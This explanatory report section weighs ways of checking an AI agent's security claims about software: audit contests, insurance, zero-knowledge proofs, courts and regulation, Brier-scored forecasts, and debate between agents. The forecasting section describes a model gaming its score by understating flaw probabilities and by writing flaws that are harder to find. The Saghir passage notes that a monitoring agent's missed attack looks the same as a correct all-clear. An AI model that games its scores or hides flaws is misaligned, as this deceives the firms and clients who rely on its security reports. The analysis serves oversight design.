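In an audit contest, many researchers examine the same code for a fixed period and share a prize. Contests are common for smart contracts. Immunefi (2026), for example, ran one for the network Base from 21 April to 4 May, with rewards of up to $250,000. On Code4rena, a pioneer of the format, the project being examined funded the prize, and separate judges decided whether each finding was valid and how serious it was.

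The organisers can reduce arguments about severity by defining it in advance. *SPECA* (2026) describes a four-week contest to find flaws in an upgrade of the Ethereum blockchain, with a $2 million prize. A flaw counted as critical if it could affect more than 50 percent of the network, high if more than 33 percent, medium if more than 5 percent and low if more than 0.01 percent. Researchers submitted 366 reports, of which 101 were valid.

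A contest also shows how much a single auditor misses. *Shuttle* (2026) entered an AI system in a contest with 896 researchers and a $50,000 prize that ended in November 2026. The organisers accepted 78 of the system's 84 findings, or 93 percent. But the system reported only 34 of the 72 confirmed flaws of high or medium severity, so an auditor whose reports are nearly always right can still miss more than half of the flaws a contest uncovers. The paper doesn't name the contest, which makes the result hard to check, and the 72 flaws exclude any that nobody found.

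A contest with no serious findings is weaker evidence if the researchers didn't expect to be paid. Zellic, which owned Code4rena, describes a standard model in which 96 percent of the money went back to the project if no high- or medium-severity flaws turned up. This gives good researchers a reason to avoid well-tested code, where a clean result would otherwise be the strongest evidence. It also means that a judge who downgrades the only serious finding from medium to low returns nearly all the money to the project.

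A long list of findings needs checking too. Zellic warns that some contest platforms count every submission separately, so 20 reports of one flaw can appear as 20 high-severity findings. It also warns that some platforms include disputed or invalid reports.

Errors in such records can spread to the tests people use to judge agents. EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses 120 flaws from 40 audits, mostly public contests. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of it and judged that at least four flaws labelled "high severity" were invalid. One supposed flaw was a subtraction that could go below zero and wrap around to a huge number, letting an attacker drain deposits. That can happen in older versions of the programming language, but in the version this program used, such a subtraction stops with an error.

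OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* explains that agents are scored on the listed flaws they find and the audit rewards attached to those flaws. An agent that correctly ignored the four invalid ones would therefore score lower. All four concern one project, Tempo, so they don't show how often contest judges are wrong. OpenZeppelin sells audits, but its explanations are specific enough for anyone to test. It also recommends a standing procedure for reassessing disputed findings.

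The judging organisation also has to still exist at the deadline. BlockBeats' *Code4rena has announced its shutdown* (2026) reports that Code4rena announced in May that it would close and that Immunefi would take over its clients and researchers. Code4rena promised to finish the contests already under way. A ten-year warranty would need a firmer plan for replacing its judge.

### Bonds, warranties and insurance

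The rewards described so far don't compensate the firm's clients. The firm could compensate them by posting a bond, a deposit that they receive if the deciding event happens. It could also give a warranty, which is a promise to repair the service or pay for losses, or buy insurance, so that another company pays. The clients then depend on whoever decides the claims.

The attack on Euler tested two layers of insurance. Sherlock covered Euler for up to $7 million, but a limit tied to the size of Sherlock's fund reduced the payout to $4.5 million, according to The Block. That was about 2 percent of what the attacker took.

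Sherlock had its own cover from Nexus Mutual, whose members vote on claims. Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* explains that members first agreed the attack was a covered event. They then checked whether each claimant had active cover, had proved a loss and had requested the right amount. They rejected Sherlock's first claim because it did not account for a $500,000 deductible, the part of a loss the insured party bears. They approved a corrected claim for $1 million and nine claims from Euler users totaling about $2.4 million.

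The voters shared the fund that paid the claims, so they had some interest in refusing them. They also had an interest in being seen to pay, because nobody buys cover from an insurer that never pays. In this case, the theft was public and the rules were written down, so there was little to dispute.

In these votes, the members had to establish that there had been a covered event and a loss. They did not decide whether Sherlock had examined the code carefully or whether the rest of Euler's code was secure. After Euler recovered most of the money and repaid its users, eight of the nine claimants said they would return their payments, even though the code had still been flawed.

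Insurance can therefore leave a false security claim unexposed. If the file-sharing service keeps its numbered links for a year and nobody uses them to read a file, no client has a loss to report to the insurer. A bond that pays when somebody demonstrates the flaw on a test copy would expose the false claim even if no client had suffered a loss.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Someone who shows an exploit to a judge has to trust the judge not to leak or use it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it convinces another person that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement could be "I know a request that makes revision 212 send an ordinary user someone else's private file". A proof would work roughly as follows:

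1. The finder and the judge agree on the exact code and on a checking program. The checking program runs the code on a given request and answers "yes" only if the forbidden event happens.
2. The finder runs the checking program on the secret request and translates every step of the run into equations. She then commits to the values in those equations with a cryptographic method that works like a sealed envelope. The judge can't see the values, and the finder can't change them.
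3. The judge challenges the finder at random. Her answers show whether the equations hold but are masked so that they don't reveal the values.

If a false proof had an even chance of surviving each challenge, it would survive 40 independent challenges about once in a trillion attempts.

*Cheesecloth*, a 2023 paper by Cuéllar and colleagues, made such proofs practical for some real software. It produced them for known flaws in older versions of widely used programs, including Heartbleed in OpenSSL and a memory error in the video software FFmpeg. Long program runs still take a lot of computation to prove because every step adds equations.

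Zero-knowledge proofs could strengthen the ledger in which Anthropic publishes a hash of each unpublished finding. The hash shows that nobody has altered the record, and a proof would add evidence that the exploit works. But the proof shows only that the exploit passes a checking program. If that program lets the request come from an administrator, the finder can produce a valid proof that shows only what an administrator is allowed to do, which no one disputes. A maintainer who sees only the proof also doesn't know what to fix.

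The method can't help the firm prove that its service has no flaws. If nobody proves that a flaw exists by the deadline, the judge learns no more than from any other unclaimed reward.

### Courts and regulators

A court can force people to produce documents and can order payments, but it rules only on the legal question before it. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its head of security, alleging that the company had misled investors about its security practices and risks. Attackers had earlier hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network-management software.

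In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed fraud claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its access controls and password rules. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, so after two years no court had decided whether the statement was fraudulent. Even a verdict on what the company said about its security wouldn't have shown whether the software was free of vulnerabilities.

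The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from suppliers that knowingly make false claims for payment. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under this law. The government alleged that Illumina sold agencies sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities, lacked an adequate security programme, and falsely said that its software met recognised security standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a system.

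That argument bears more directly on the code than the SolarWinds case does, because it doesn't require an attack. But Illumina settled without any finding of liability, and the allegations were mainly about what the company did and said. A company may also settle because a trial would cost more.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, for example when the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

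A court applying the directive could find that a program lacked the safety people were entitled to expect. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Reading a file doesn't destroy or corrupt it, so the numbered links would probably fall outside the directive, although data-protection law might apply. The library flaw that let an upload overwrite files would fit better if the files were personal, such as family photographs.

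The directive also generally gives a claimant three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale. If flaws stay hidden for four years on average and people find them at a constant rate, about 8 percent would still be hidden after ten years.

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to handle flaws that emerge during a support period. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act would cover the version of the file-sharing program that clients install themselves, but generally not a service that exists only as a website.

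The requirement covers only "known" flaws, so a program with an undiscovered flaw can comply. The makers of most products may also assess their own compliance. A regulator's finding that a firm ignored a reported flaw would be strong evidence about the firm, but the absence of such a finding would be weak evidence that the code is secure.

### Scoring an agent's forecasts

The firm could also ask the agent for a probability, for example that somebody will find a serious flaw in a program within a year. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if somebody finds such a flaw by then and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better.

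Suppose the agent estimates a 10 percent chance that somebody will find a flaw. If somebody does, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If nobody does, it is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

An agent gets the best average score by giving its honest probability. If the true chance of a discovery is q and the agent says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last part doesn't depend on the agent's answer, and the first part is smallest when p equals q. But q is the chance that somebody finds a flaw, while the firm wants to know the chance that a flaw exists.

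Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, and 40 of them have a serious flaw. If flaws stay hidden for four years on average, people will find about 22 percent of them, or about 9, in the first year. An agent that gives each program a 40 percent chance of being flawed is exactly right, while one that gives 5 percent is overconfident.

| Answer for every program | Average score when 9 flaws come to light | Average score if all 40 came to light |
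|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The accurate agent would score better if every flaw were known, but after one year of discoveries the overconfident agent scores more than twice as well, because the 31 undiscovered flaws count as successes.

If developers trained a model on these scores, it would learn to answer 9 percent. That would be a good forecast of how often flaws are found, but a firm that read it as the chance that a flaw exists would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than four. The model could also improve its score by writing flaws that are harder to find.

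Saghir's *The verification asymmetry* describes the same problem for agents that watch computer systems for attacks. A correct "all clear" looks the same as one from an agent that missed an attack, so developers don't know which reports to reward.

The firm can improve the scores by paying for a thorough search for flaws. It could have the agent give its forecasts first, then choose 10 of the 100 programs at random and audit only those. At $11,520 each, the audits would cost about $115,000 instead of $1.15 million. If the auditors catch 90 percent of flaws, the forecast that scores best rises from 9 to 36 percent, close to the true rate of 40 percent. Ten programs are too few for a precise score, but the agent can't tailor its forecasts to the programs that will be audited.

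### Debate between agents

A second agent can also challenge the claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that a judge who couldn't spot a false argument alone would recognise it once an opponent pointed out the error.

For the file-sharing service, one agent would argue that no user can read another's unshared files, and a critic would try to refute it. If the critic supplies a request from one account that opens another user's unshared file, the judge can run it and settle the claim without deciding which agent is more trustworthy. If the critic finds nothing, the judge learns only that another attack failed, and the critic may be a copy of the agent that wrote the code.

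Experiments with debate have mostly used questions with known answers. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent without one. For model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. The debaters could quote passages from the story, and one passage was often enough to expose a wrong answer, but a program rarely has a passage that shows it has no flaws.

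Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year. Debate helped AI judges when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. On other tasks, including mathematics and coding, the benefit over letting the judge answer alone was mixed. A judge who can already read the code may therefore gain less from arguments about it.

At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. All three experiments used models that are now well out of date, so current critics may find many more flaws.

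Developers can also train an attacking agent and a defending agent against each other. Saghir accepts that this gives the defender a usable score, because the attacker's actions are recorded. But the defender learns only about attacks the attacker can produce, and a simulated network leaves out much of what happens in a real one. The firm then has to establish how complete the attacker's skills are, which is as hard as establishing the original claim.

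The firm can at least test a critic on planted flaws before the debate, as it could test auditors. It can also refuse to count any objection that doesn't come with a request the judge can run. That rule stops a critic from winning with a persuasive but false objection, though it also excludes real flaws that are hard to trigger.
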